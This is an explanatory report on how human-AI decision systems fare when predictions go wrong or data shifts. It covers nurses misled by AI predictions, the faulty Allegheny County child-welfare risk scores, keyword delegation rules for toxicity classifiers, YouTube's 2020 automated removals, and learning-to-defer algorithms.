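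The clinicians' 12-point loss is similar to the nurses' result when judged by error rates. Alone, the clinicians gave a treatment to 69% of the patients who needed it and to 40% of those who didn't, a gap of 29 points. When they saw the wrong predictions, they treated 59% and 55%, a gap of 4 points. That is a change of about −86% on the scale used for the nurses. The confidence intervals on these rates are wide, so the match is only rough, but the collapse evidently isn't limited to students.

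### Why separate tests did not predict the joint result

Nurses working without AI easily assessed some patients on whom the algorithm did badly, so in principle they could have corrected its errors. But when they saw a misleading prediction for these patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

The nurses could still see the vital signs and laboratory results, and the annotations sometimes pointed to data that did not support the prediction. Shown without the prediction, the annotations helped and harmed in the same way as the prediction did, but less. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference. In the press release, Rayo attributes this to the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelming whatever effect the annotations had.

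According to AI Frontiers, follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers think the prediction changed how nurses reasoned about the patient, and do not attribute the problem to laziness or a conscious decision to defer to the machine. Their explanation is harder to establish than the ratings, but a hospital would have the same problem whichever explanation is right.

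The result shows a flaw in a common way of forecasting a hybrid's accuracy. An analyst tests the nurses and the algorithm separately, finds that they fail on different patients, and assumes the hybrid will give the better of the two answers each time. In the formula for advice on bail and biography predictions, this means assuming that people follow wrong predictions only as often as they would have made the same mistake unaided. An analyst can measure how often people actually follow wrong predictions only by showing them the predictions.

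Hiding a model's wrong predictions may not restore clinicians' unaided performance. Jabbour and colleagues had the model withhold its wrong predictions from some clinicians and display a message that it deferred to them. Separate tests implied that these clinicians would return to the unaided accuracy of 62%, but they scored 55%. That shortfall was not statistically significant, but the share of patients needing treatment who went untreated rose significantly, from 31% to 42%. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which a system in actual use could not do.

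### How many misleading predictions cancel the benefit

Morey, Rayo and Woods varied the quality of the predictions by choosing cases. They did not follow a hospital through a new patient population or a change of equipment, so applying their results to a changed environment requires a model. The model below uses simplified numbers for illustration and is not a finding of the study.

Assume that every prediction is one of two types. Good ones improve the nurses' separation of patients by 60%, the midpoint of the reported gains, and misleading ones worsen it by 108%, the midpoint of the reported losses. If a share p of cases carries misleading predictions, then

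average change = 60(1 − p) − 108p = 60 − 168p

The average benefit is zero when p is 60/168, or about 36%. Using the ends of the reported ranges instead of the midpoints puts the break-even point between 31% and 41%.

Suppose a hospital's tool gives misleading predictions for 10% of patients, and a change in the environment raises that to 30%. The advised nurses' lead over unaided nurses shrinks from 43% to 10%, but the hospital should still keep the tool. At 40%, it would do better to switch the tool off. Staff would see no sharp drop at that point, because each additional misleading case reduces the lead by the same amount.

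The break-even point depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, here 1.8 to 1. Most real predictions are neither the most correct nor the most misleading, so both effects should be smaller in practice, and the break-even point stays the same only if they shrink by the same proportion. The model also gives equal weight to losing and gaining a unit of separation. If a hospital counts losses three times as heavily, because a missed emergency can kill, the break-even point falls to about 16%.

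The study had 462 participants but only ten patient cases, so its figures for the extremes rest on a handful of patients, and a different ten could give a different ratio. It also included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show how experience affects the results. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that a ward of senior staff might have a higher threshold than a class of students.

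### Harder images and a worse machine

The model assumes that nurses keep treating predictions the same way when the cases change. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In the study, 320 people recruited online judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Half worked on a normal set of 30 pairs, and half on a hard set of pairs chosen because earlier participants had been unsure about them or got them wrong.

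Participants first gave their own answer. Most then saw a machine's suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers started from a real face-matching system that was over 95% accurate and reversed its output on some pairs to create machines that were right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time. The table shows people's percentage accuracy before and after the suggestion, and each entry is based on 20 people.

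| Machine's accuracy | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 67 → 67 | 57 → 57 |
| 95% | 71 → 80 | 58 → 65 |
| 50% | 69 → 66 | 55 → 56 |
| 5% | 64 → 61 | 54 → 38 |

On normal pairs, a machine that was almost always wrong lowered people's performance by only 3 points. On hard pairs it lowered performance by 16 points, more than twice the gain from the best machine. After the task, people who had worked on normal pairs rated the more accurate machines as more useful, but accuracy made much less difference to the ratings from people who had worked on hard pairs. A change that makes cases harder, such as worse lighting at a border gate, may therefore make the machine less accurate and also make people less able to notice its decline.

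The table can be read as a before and after, although different people supplied each entry. If the images go from normal to hard and the machine's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, the hybrid's accuracy falls from 80% to 56%. The accuracy of people alone falls from 67% to 57%, so the hybrid loses its lead and ends up about level with them. If the machine's accuracy falls to 5% instead, the hybrid's falls to 38%, far below the 57% for people alone. The groups are small, so each average is uncertain by about ten points either way, and only the larger differences mean much.

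No ordinary change would make a face-matching system wrong on 95% of all pairs, but it could easily be wrong that often on one kind of image. The nurses' most misleading cases were similar, because the tool failed on them but otherwise worked. This may be why the nurses did badly on cases they could otherwise handle, while the face-matchers mostly stayed accurate on normal pairs. Confident people soon suspect that a system is broken if it contradicts them on nearly every pair, but they have little reason to suspect that a usually sensible tool is wrong about a particular patient. The face-matchers had also chosen an answer before seeing the suggestion, which may have made them slower to give up their answer.

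Four other groups in the experiment worked with a machine whose accuracy changed. In the declining version, it was right on 95% of the first ten pairs, 50% of the next ten and 5% of the last ten. Among people who judged normal pairs and did not know about the change, final answers were 4 points less accurate than first answers. Averaging the results for the three fixed machines would have predicted a gain of 1 point, so people seem to have kept some of their early trust in the machine after it became less accurate. Others were notified each time the machine changed, but not told whether the new one was better or worse, and their accuracy fell by only 1 point.

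This evidence is weak because it rests on a three-point difference between two groups of 20. On hard pairs the decline made almost no difference with or without a notice, and Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues suggest that people never recognised the machine as good on those pairs. Still, telling people that a model has been updated takes almost no effort. A notice wouldn't help when the patients or cameras change but the software doesn't, because nobody would know about the change to announce it.

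### Testing the person and the machine together

Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that developers should at least measure people and AI together, and do so over the whole range of the AI's performance, from strong to weak (summarised in Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025). An average over typical cases would hide the collapse, because misleading predictions are rare among them.

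The method they propose is joint activity testing, which their laboratory has developed since 2020. Testers assemble cases of increasing difficulty, including some where the AI does well, some where it is middling and some where it fails. People work through the cases with and without the AI, and the testers plot joint performance against difficulty. How performance changes as cases get harder matters as much as how high it is. Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the aim is to anticipate how the system will respond to situations that nobody tested.

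This is a better test than the usual one for a hybrid facing distribution shift. A tester can't collect next year's patients in advance, but can find or construct cases on which today's algorithm is wrong and see whether nurses recover from the error. The first requirement also has support from outside the group. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to the dominant style of AI evaluation because it focuses on how well systems perform autonomously.

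In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that offers the method to industry, Ohio State University promises predictions beyond the test conditions and the detection of brittleness in rare scenarios. This claim about untested situations deserves more caution. A trend across ten cases may not continue beyond them, and the researchers themselves write in AI Frontiers that no pre-deployment test can cover the variety of real situations. They conclude that developers should do more than patch the failures that tests reveal, and should concentrate on helping professionals recognise and recover from failures that no test found. Morey and Rayo have an interest in the method's success, since Ohio State University lists it under their names with a licensing manager.

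Testing people together with an algorithm is slower and more expensive than running the algorithm on stored data, and it takes considerable expertise to plan. Most of the laboratory's earlier studies had 20 to 30 participants. The nursing study reached 462 partly because enrolment was tied to a course activity, an option few hospitals have. The researchers are building software to prepare test cases faster and writing a guide to simplified analysis.

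A hospital need not repeat all of the testing whenever the environment changes. A joint test estimates how much good predictions help and how much misleading ones hurt. If the hospital later checks the algorithm against outcomes and finds that misleading predictions have risen from 10% to 30% of cases, it can put the new share into a calculation like the one above without recruiting nurses again. This assumes that nurses still respond to wrong predictions as they did in the test. If the new cases are also harder for nurses to read, the face-matching results suggest that the old estimate of the harm will be too low.

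## Child-welfare screeners shown wrongly computed risk scores

Call screeners at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled wrong predictions much better than nurses who were swayed by misleading predictions despite having the patient's data on the same screen. A software fault gave the screeners wrong risk scores between August 2016 and December 2017. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the screeners' decisions on correctly and wrongly scored calls.

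The evidence covers screeners working alone, before the county had the tool, and screeners who were shown its risk scores afterwards. The tool never decided a case by itself, so researchers can only calculate what it would have decided.

### What the screeners decide

The county receives about 15,000 calls of concern about children each year, according to Allegheny County DHS's *FY 2025-2026 Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025). Many are about a family need such as housing rather than abuse. Staff must investigate any call that alleges bodily injury or sexual abuse. They can choose whether to investigate most others, which the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) describes as reports of poor supervision, unsanitary homes, truancy or a parent's drug use. Screening a call in sends a social worker to the family. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless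 investigation.

Screeners know what the caller reported, and they can search hundreds of items in county records, including earlier welfare cases and criminal history. Since August 2016 they have also had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. The county's developers trained the first version's two models on calls from 2010 to 2014. One estimated the chance of another call about the same child, and the other estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home. The tool sorted each estimate into one of 20 bands and displayed the highest band that either model gave for any child in the family. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool displayed a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen the call out.

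### The fault

Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could treat a parent with a long history of welfare cases as having none. De-Arteaga and colleagues had scores that were later recalculated from the right inputs. Below, "correct score" means the score a working tool would have displayed, which could still be wrong about the child's risk.

In an extended version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) give counts for 10,946 calls. The displayed score was too low on 53% of them, too high on 24% and exactly right on only 22%. Most errors were small, and only about 10% of cases were off by more than five points. The flag did worse, appearing on only 891 of the 2,849 calls that should have had it and by mistake on 41 others.

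### How often screeners followed the score

The original analysis covers 11,802 calls on which the screeners saw a score and were free to decide. If they had relied only on the displayed score, calls with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated whether or not that score was correct. The table shows the screeners' actual decisions.

| Calls | Screened in | Screened out |
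|---|---|---|
| Flag displayed (all) | 66% | 34% |
| Flag displayed by mistake | 57% | 43% |
| Score of 11–15 displayed, correct score higher | almost 60% | just over 40% |
| Score of 11–15 displayed, all other calls | about 30% | about 70% |

Among calls with mid-range scores, screeners were about twice as likely to send a call for investigation if its score was too low. The investigations mostly supported these decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated mid-range calls whose score was too low, and for 15% of the other investigated calls in that range.

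The missing flags had no visible effect. In Fogliato and colleagues' version of the data, screeners investigated about 77% of the calls that should have carried a flag, whether or not the flag appeared. (The two versions select calls somewhat differently, so their percentages don't match.) The formula for advice on bail predictions shows how unusual this is. If an investigation counts as the right answer on these calls, r, the rate of following the tool when it is right, is 0.77, and w, the rate of following it when it is wrong, is 0.23, so the multiplier r + w − 1 is 0. The fault cut the tool's accuracy on these calls from 100% to 31%, but the hybrid's stayed at 77%.

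But a multiplier of 0 also describes someone who never looks at the flag. The main evidence that screeners used the tool is that their decisions changed when it arrived in August 2016. The share of calls they investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that a working tool would have flagged, and fell from 61% to 49% among all others. The flag can't explain much of the rise, since it was usually missing. Fogliato and colleagues note that the displayed scores on these calls were mostly still high, and suggest that the tool may have drawn attention to signs of risk in a family's history.

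Something else may have changed at the same time. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of a change in policy or in the type of calls, but *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) mentions several changes in policy and practice around then. The evidence that wrong scores did little damage is stronger than the evidence that the tool improved anyone's decisions.

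This is still the strongest field evidence that people can protect a hybrid system when its machine component fails. The screeners were deciding about real families, and nobody had told them the scores might be wrong. Researchers could later compare each displayed score with the correct one, and the home visits gave them a second check. An experiment could not ethically give screeners wrong scores for real children.

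The evidence is much weaker for false alarms. There were only 41 mistaken flags, so the 57% in the table has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues also compared these calls with unflagged calls that had similar correct scores. The mistaken flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, although the families were less likely to need services. The apparent increase in investigations didn't meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance, but it may be a sign of overreliance in the one situation where disagreeing with the tool took extra effort.

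### Information the score lacked

The obvious explanation for the screeners' success is that they had private information, meaning facts the tool lacked. They always knew the caller's allegation, which was relevant but not an input to the model. The fault also made the tool read some records as zeros, but those records were still correct in the county's database, where anyone could look them up.

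A different failure could easily remove the second advantage. If the database itself had been wrong, the screener and the tool would both have used the same incorrect family history, and only information from the call could have corrected it.

Access to the right data can't be the whole explanation, since the nurses had it too. The order of work may matter. According to Cheng and colleagues, a caseworker gathers the facts and recommends a decision before running the tool, and a supervisor then reviews the report with the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that staff had time to inspect the records and that many had learned the job without a score. They couldn't vary any of these conditions, so the relative importance of each is unknown.

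The pattern of the errors probably also helped screeners notice them. The errors differed in size and direction from call to call, so a screener who was used to seeing high scores for families with long records could find a low one odd. If a fault had taken four points off every score, no single call would have stood out. However, Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of an error from the facts of the case. Among investigated calls with similar correct scores, those whose displayed score was too low had 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. The tool was therefore underrating families who were in more trouble than even the correct score implied, and some of that trouble may have been clear from the call.

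People's private information can also change once they have a tool. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that randomly chose the families for which workers could use an algorithmic tool. Children came to less harm when workers had the tool, and the workers' discussions shifted towards topics that complemented its inputs. This division of labour is sensible while the tool works, but workers who rely on the tool to read the records are less likely to notice when it misreads them, as the Allegheny County tool did.

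### How screeners judge the tool

Cheng and colleagues visited the Allegheny office in July 2021, where they observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Nine of the 13 said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. One caseworker wanted to screen out a call with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Another recommended investigating a call that scored 11 because the combination of a drug allegation, young children, earlier truancy and bad teeth worried her, though one or two of these alone would not have.

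*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that workers' reliance on the tool depended on what they knew about the case beyond the model's data and on how they believed the tool's abilities compared with their own. It also depended on pressure from the organisation and on workers' awareness that the tool predicts something other than what they are trying to decide. Screeners had little basis for their beliefs about the tool. In earlier research described in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they received minimal information about how it worked and made a collaborative game of learning more.

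The tool's first version predicted removals and repeat calls over two years, whereas the screeners Cheng and colleagues observed were asking whether a child was safe now. Because of this mismatch, a screener may reject a score without having detected any error in it. This protects the hybrid system when the score is wrong, but it can also lead screeners to discard good advice.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found similar habits in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they attributed the conflict to the algorithm's reliance on old data and lack of context, and rarely changed their decision. If screeners elsewhere behave the same way, a fault that moves a score from 9 to 12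 will do little harm, but one that moves a score from 19 to 12 will remove a warning they would have noticed.

It is still unclear whether the hybrid in Allegheny County was more accurate than the tool alone. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and workers with the tool were right for 46.5%. After the county sent corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) got 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, and they no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

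The main finding held after the correction. The tool alone would have screened in Black children at a rate 17.9 percentage points higher than the rate for white children. The gap was 7.1 points for workers using the tool.

### A faulty input and an outdated model

The fault changed the tool's inputs, but families and the hotline's work stayed much the same, so there was no reason for screeners' own skill to decline. A distribution shift can weaken both the screeners and the tool. If a new drug spread through the county, for example, screeners might underrate its danger to children, just as a model trained on older cases would. The Allegheny evidence covers the easier case, in which the tool failed but the screeners were as skilled as ever.

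No one can calculate the hybrid's drop in performance either, because social workers find out whether a family needs help only if they investigate. In the original analysis, screeners sent only about 45% of calls for investigation. For the rest, researchers have only indirect signs, such as a second call. The screening decision can also affect the outcome, because an investigation may itself lead to a child's removal.

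Screeners overrode wrong scores for well over a year, apparently without realising that the software was at fault. They already believed that the tool missed context, so they could attribute every strange score to that. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. A model that slowly goes out of date would produce the same kind of disagreement, a little more often each year. Screeners might handle each call well and still never report a problem, so somebody would have to track how often they disagree with the tool and what happens to the families afterwards.

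The county still uses the tool. Allegheny County DHS's official page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as a support for professional judgement, not a replacement. A second version, introduced in November 2018, no longer predicts repeat calls or uses data on public assistance. *The Number That Knocks*, from the campaign newsletter PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), claims that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the tool has been open since 2022 without public findings.

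The staff may have changed more than the software. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of child-abuse hotline screeners, found that less experienced workers made decisions that matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. Anyone hired in Allegheny County since August 2016 has always had a score when screening calls. Even if nobody loses skill through long use of the tool, normal turnover will gradually replace the people who learned to read the records without a score.

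## Content moderation with human-written rules and with fewer human reviewers

The screeners in Allegheny County could override a bad risk score because a person looked at every call. Large websites receive too many comments and videos for people to review each one, so their staff often decide which kinds of content the software may act on alone. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested how well people make that decision when a classifier is applied to comments like those it was trained on, and when it is applied to comments from another site.

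### How a rule works

Moderators on Reddit, a network of discussion forums, use a tool called AutoModerator, which can report or delete every comment that contains a listed word. It makes many mistakes, because people also swear in friendly comments. Under conditional delegation, a moderator still lists words, but the system reports a comment only if it contains a listed word and a classifier predicts that it is toxic. In the experiment, the system ignored all other comments, including those the classifier predicted to be toxic. A deployed system could send these to a human moderator instead, which would make it a deferral system with a handwritten rule.

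To write a rule, a participant searched for a word and read comments containing it, each shown with the classifier's prediction. If the predictions looked reliable, the participant added the word to a list. The list was the participant's attempt to identify what Lai and colleagues call the classifier's trustworthy region, meaning the comments on which it is reliable.

The classifier learned from 70,000 Wikipedia comments. The familiar test data were 23,000 further comments from Wikipedia, and the unfamiliar data were 22,000 comments from Reddit. Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowdworkers, excluded six who did badly on four simple trial questions, and had half of the participants write rules for each site. On each site there were four groups of about 30:

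- The first saw the classifier's predictions.
- The second also saw highlights on the words behind each toxic prediction.
- The third had both of these and a list of the 15 words that most often drove the predictions.
- The fourth never saw the classifier and wrote plain keyword rules, as for AutoModerator.

Participants had to submit at least ten words each. They earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones.

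### Precision and coverage

Precision is the share of reported comments that are toxic, and coverage is the number of toxic comments the system reports. Lai and colleagues measured the two together by subtracting the number of harmless comments reported from the number of toxic comments reported. This difference is called "net reports" below. Each cell in the table gives the result for Wikipedia and then for Reddit.

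| | Precision | Net reports |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89% → 54% | about 1,900 → about 600 |
| Classifier with rules, predictions shown | 94% → 68% | 860 → 1,514 |
| Classifier with rules, highlights added | 95% → 64% | 846 → 1,188 |
| Classifier with rules, word list added | 94% → 59% | 941 → 984 |
| Keywords without the classifier | 79% → 69% | 488 → 1,722 |

(The net reports for the classifier alone follow from its published precision, recall and accuracy, and rounding could put them off by about 200.)

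On Wikipedia, the hybrids were more precise than either the classifier or the keywords alone. Lai and colleagues call this complementary performance, but it holds only for precision. The classifier alone caught 71% of the toxic comments, while the figures in the table imply that the hybrids caught roughly a third. A forum that considered missed abuse as bad as mistaken reports would have done better to let the classifier act on every comment. Most participants stopped soon after the required ten words, and longer lists would have narrowed the gap in toxic comments caught.

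Participants also tended to choose words because they were offensive, although how well the classifier could judge uses of a word mattered more. The most productive rule for Wikipedia was the word "you", which by itself yielded 1,272 net reports, more than the average participant's whole list, because the classifier was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

The classifier's precision was 35 points lower on Reddit than on Wikipedia. The hybrids' precision was 27 to 35 points lower, while that of the keyword rules people wrote without the classifier was only 9 points lower. On Reddit, the hybrids were still more precise than the classifier, but none beat the keyword rules, and the group with the word list did significantly worse than the rules. The study tested no other human-only method, and a moderator reading each comment would presumably do better.

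### Why Reddit was harder

Lai and colleagues had expected trustworthy regions to be harder to find in unfamiliar data, because a classifier is likely to rely more on spurious patterns there. Patterns that worked on the old comments may have little to do with abuse in the new ones, so the classifier's correct predictions are less likely to cluster around words that a person could pick out. In the bail and biography experiment, Liu, Lai and Tan had hoped that a weaker AI would leave people more to contribute. People who write delegation rules have less room to make up for a weak classifier. They can stop it from acting where it is inaccurate but can't correct its predictions, so the hybrid needs a classifier that is accurate in at least some regions of the data.

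The results mostly support this. On Wikipedia, rules based on most of the 15 words that drove the predictions would have been more precise than the classifier alone, but on Reddit only six would have been. The participants' rules cut the share of mistaken reports on Wikipedia by about half, from 11% to under 6%. On Reddit, they cut it by a smaller proportion, from 46% to between 32% and 41%.

An alternative to a human-written rule is to let the classifier act only when it is very confident. On Reddit, setting the confidence threshold at 0.93 raised precision only to 58%, slightly less than using a rule that a crowdworker wrote in ten minutes.

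The classifier's problem on Reddit was almost entirely false alarms. It caught 78% of toxic comments, more than on Wikipedia, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 22% of harmless comments, up from just over 1% on Wikipedia. Seeing its predictions may have misled people. In each group that saw them, more than half chose a swear word that Reddit users often write without hostility. That word was not among the ten most popular choices of the people who worked without the classifier.

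Lai and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia and Reddit differ in more than how familiar they are to the classifier. Crowdworkers may know Reddit's language better than Wikipedia's. Two insults also happened to mark toxicity so well in the Reddit data that reporting every comment containing either one would have outperformed the classifier. The keywords might not have outperformed it on another forum.

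### What happens to a rule when conditions change

Participants wrote their Reddit rules while searching Reddit comments, so the study did not test rules written for Wikipedia on Reddit. Such a test would be closer to what happens when a forum's users change and its old rules stay in force. The same swear word illustrates how inaccurate an old rule could become. On Wikipedia, it was a precise rule, and at least 60% of the participants who saw predictions chose it. On Reddit, its precision was no better than the classifier's overall 54%, so at least 46% of the reports under the old rule would have been wrong.

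This failure differs from the nurses' overreliance because a person who writes a rule judges the classifier once, and the system applies that judgement to every later comment. A moderator may know that gamers have started using an old insult as a greeting, but this makes no difference until the moderator edits the list. If removal is fully automatic, the moderator may never see the comments that would prompt an edit.

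Users may complain when the system removes their comments by mistake, but the rule's author receives no complaint about a new insult that is on nobody's list. The system takes no action on that insult even if the classifier recognises it. Replacing the classifier also makes the rules out of date, because they reflect the old model's strengths and may limit a better one.

Handwritten rules and deferral rules that an algorithm learns from past decisions go out of date in the same way, but a moderator can repair a handwritten rule in seconds by deleting a word, which isn't possible with a learned rule. Lai and colleagues note that Reddit moderators often revise their AutoModerator rules, but their experiment did not include revisions, and they leave the monitoring of rules after deployment to future research.

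How soon people notice a classifier's errors depends on where its reports go. Lai and colleagues tried a version of their classifier on a Reddit forum, where it reported comments to the moderators. So many reports were wrong that the moderators asked the researchers to shut it down. If it had deleted the comments directly, the moderators would have had much less evidence of its errors.

### YouTube without most of its reviewers

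In the spring of 2020, several large platforms sent reviewers home because of the coronavirus pandemic and let software act alone on a much wider range of content. Michigan Public (2020) reported Mark Zuckerberg's warning that automated review might make Facebook "a little less effective in the near term", and similar warnings from Twitter and YouTube.

YouTube normally uses software to flag potentially harmful videos and people to review them. In March 2020, YouTube announced that the software would start removing some videos without human review, and that some of the removed videos might not break any rule. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), limiting removals to what its remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. In two areas, violent extremism and child safety, YouTube knowingly accepted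 lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

The table shows the removals, appeals and reinstatements that followed. The removal figures for 2020 come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeal figures from MyJoyOnline, and the reinstatement figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The figures for late 2019 come from Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). All the figures originate with YouTube.

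| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 108,779 | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | 23,471 | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Reinstatements per 100 appeals | 22 | 25 | 50 |
| Reinstatements per 100 removals | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

These counts show that removals nearly doubled between the two quarters of 2020, although YouTube wrote "more than double". Compared with April to June 2019, the rise is only 27%. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives 8,988,500 removals for that earlier quarter. The late-2019 column is also uncertain, because YouTube changed how it counts appeals in June 2020 and corrected the late-2019 reinstatements.

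### Lost reviewers and changed videos

The videos changed that spring as well as the number of reviewers. International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* reports that YouTube also attributed the rise in removals to people stuck at home making more videos, though it declined to say how many more. The subjects of the videos must have changed too, if only because of the pandemic.

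YouTube's removals and appeals grew by about the same proportion after the change, with 2.7 appeals for every 100 removals before it and 2.9 after. But the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. More uploads of the same kind, judged as before, can't explain this, because reinstatements would then have grown only about as much as appeals. A surge in borderline videos could in principle explain it, but the more likely reason is that a person had usually checked a video before YouTube removed it, whereas after the change the appeal was often the first time anyone looked.

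Facebook was in a roughly comparable position. Its users were also at home, and it had also lost moderators, but it reported less enforcement as a result, according to International Business Times. Losing moderators led to more removals on one platform and fewer on the other, so the effect seems to have depended mainly on how each company set up its software. When a hybrid system loses its human reviewers, its operator has to choose between acting on unchecked predictions and leaving cases undecided.

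### How many removals were wrong

YouTube's figures are consistent with anywhere from about 161,000 to several million wrongful removals. The lower number counts only the videos it reinstated. The upper estimate is based on YouTube's statement that its reviewers clear millions of software-flagged videos in a normal quarter. If they clear only two million and about six million are removed, about a quarter of the flagged videos broke no rule. The extra 5.3 million removals that spring could mostly be videos that a reviewer would have cleared.

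The 50% success rate on appeal cannot be applied to all 11.4 million removals, because uploaders choose whether to appeal, and those who know they broke a rule have little reason to. The appeal rate is also hard to interpret. YouTube stopped issuing strikes (penalties against an uploader's account) for most of the removals that nobody had reviewed, and an uploader without a strike has less to gain from an appeal.

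A successful appeal doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong, because moderators disagree with one another. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit forums, found that moderators disputed one case in seven.

The published counts also omit the harmful videos that stayed online. If the software caught many harmful videos that reviewers would have been too slow to reach, YouTube's overall accuracy could even have improved while wrongful removals multiplied. The episode compares a hybrid with something close to the machine alone, on different videos, and includes no measurement of people alone. It is decent evidence that reviewers had been stopping many mistaken removals, but it doesn't show how much accuracy fell for the hybrid, the software or the reviewers.

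By September YouTube, which had the full data, was bringing reviewers back, so it evidently preferred to rely more on humans. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020), a blog post that quotes the Financial Times, puts the review team at 10,000 people and describes the machines as "overzealous censors". Tubefilter quotes Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, as saying the machines couldn't be as precise as humans.

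### The division of work in 2025 and 2026

YouTube still uses both automated systems and human reviewers. According to its help pages, it trains the automated systems on past human reviews and continuously supplies most of them with new reviews. Videos that users report go to human reviewers, who work around the clock. In March 2025, YouTube added a further check to its decisions about whether a video is suitable for advertising. A person may carry out this check, and it can delay the decision by up to a day.

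Google's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under a European code on disinformation, describes machine learning as well suited to finding content similar to what YouTube has already removed. Used this way, the software handles mainly in-distribution cases and is most likely to miss new kinds of harmful video.

A March 2025 copy of Google's *Transparency Report* lists 9,456,987 removals, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements in one quarter. That is 15 reinstatements per 100 appeals and 0.8 per 100 removals, close to the rate before the reviewers went home. The comparison is approximate because YouTube has changed its counting rules several times since 2020 and some reinstatements belong to earlier quarters.

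Other platforms in the European Union make a similar trade-off. *Trading nuance for scale?* found that automated moderation decisions tend to be faster and more uniform across countries than manual ones. When a word changes meaning in only one country, a uniform automated decision is likely to be wrong there.

European law now requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. In 2020, nobody outside YouTube could work out these figures for its software. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The software's error rate would show whether it had become less accurate, but a regulator would need a separate measurement to find out how many of its errors the reviewers catch.

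Independent checks on the final decisions are still rare. Appeals Centre Europe, a body that settles disputes between users and platforms, received 343 eligible disputes about YouTube between November 2024 and August 2025. SpaceDaily (2025) reported that the centre could decide only 29 of them because YouTube had not supplied the disputed content.

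## Deferral algorithms when the data or the expert changes

The crowdworkers who wrote keyword rules had to judge where a classifier was reliable. In an approach called learning to defer, an algorithm learns this from data instead. It estimates how likely the machine and a human expert are to be right about each case, and sends the case to whichever is more likely. The learned rule can draw much finer distinctions than a list of words, but it depends on how accurate the machine and the expert were when developers collected the data.

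### How an algorithm learns to defer

Developers start with past cases, each labeled with its true category and what the expert said about it. The system uses these to learn a classifier and a rule for when to use the classifier. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, which Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020.

Training charges the system one point for every wrong final answer, whoever gave it. Write y for the true category, ŷ for the machine's answer and m for the expert's. Let d be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if the machine keeps it. The loss on one case is

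loss = (1 − d) · 1[ŷ ≠ y] + d · 1[m ≠ y]

where 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A machine error costs a point only on a kept case, and an expert error only on a deferred one.

The machine's best answer is the category it finds most probable, so its chance of being right is the probability of that category. The expected loss is therefore smallest if the system defers whenever

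P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

where x is what the system knows about the case and k runs through the categories. In words, the system defers when the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right about this case.

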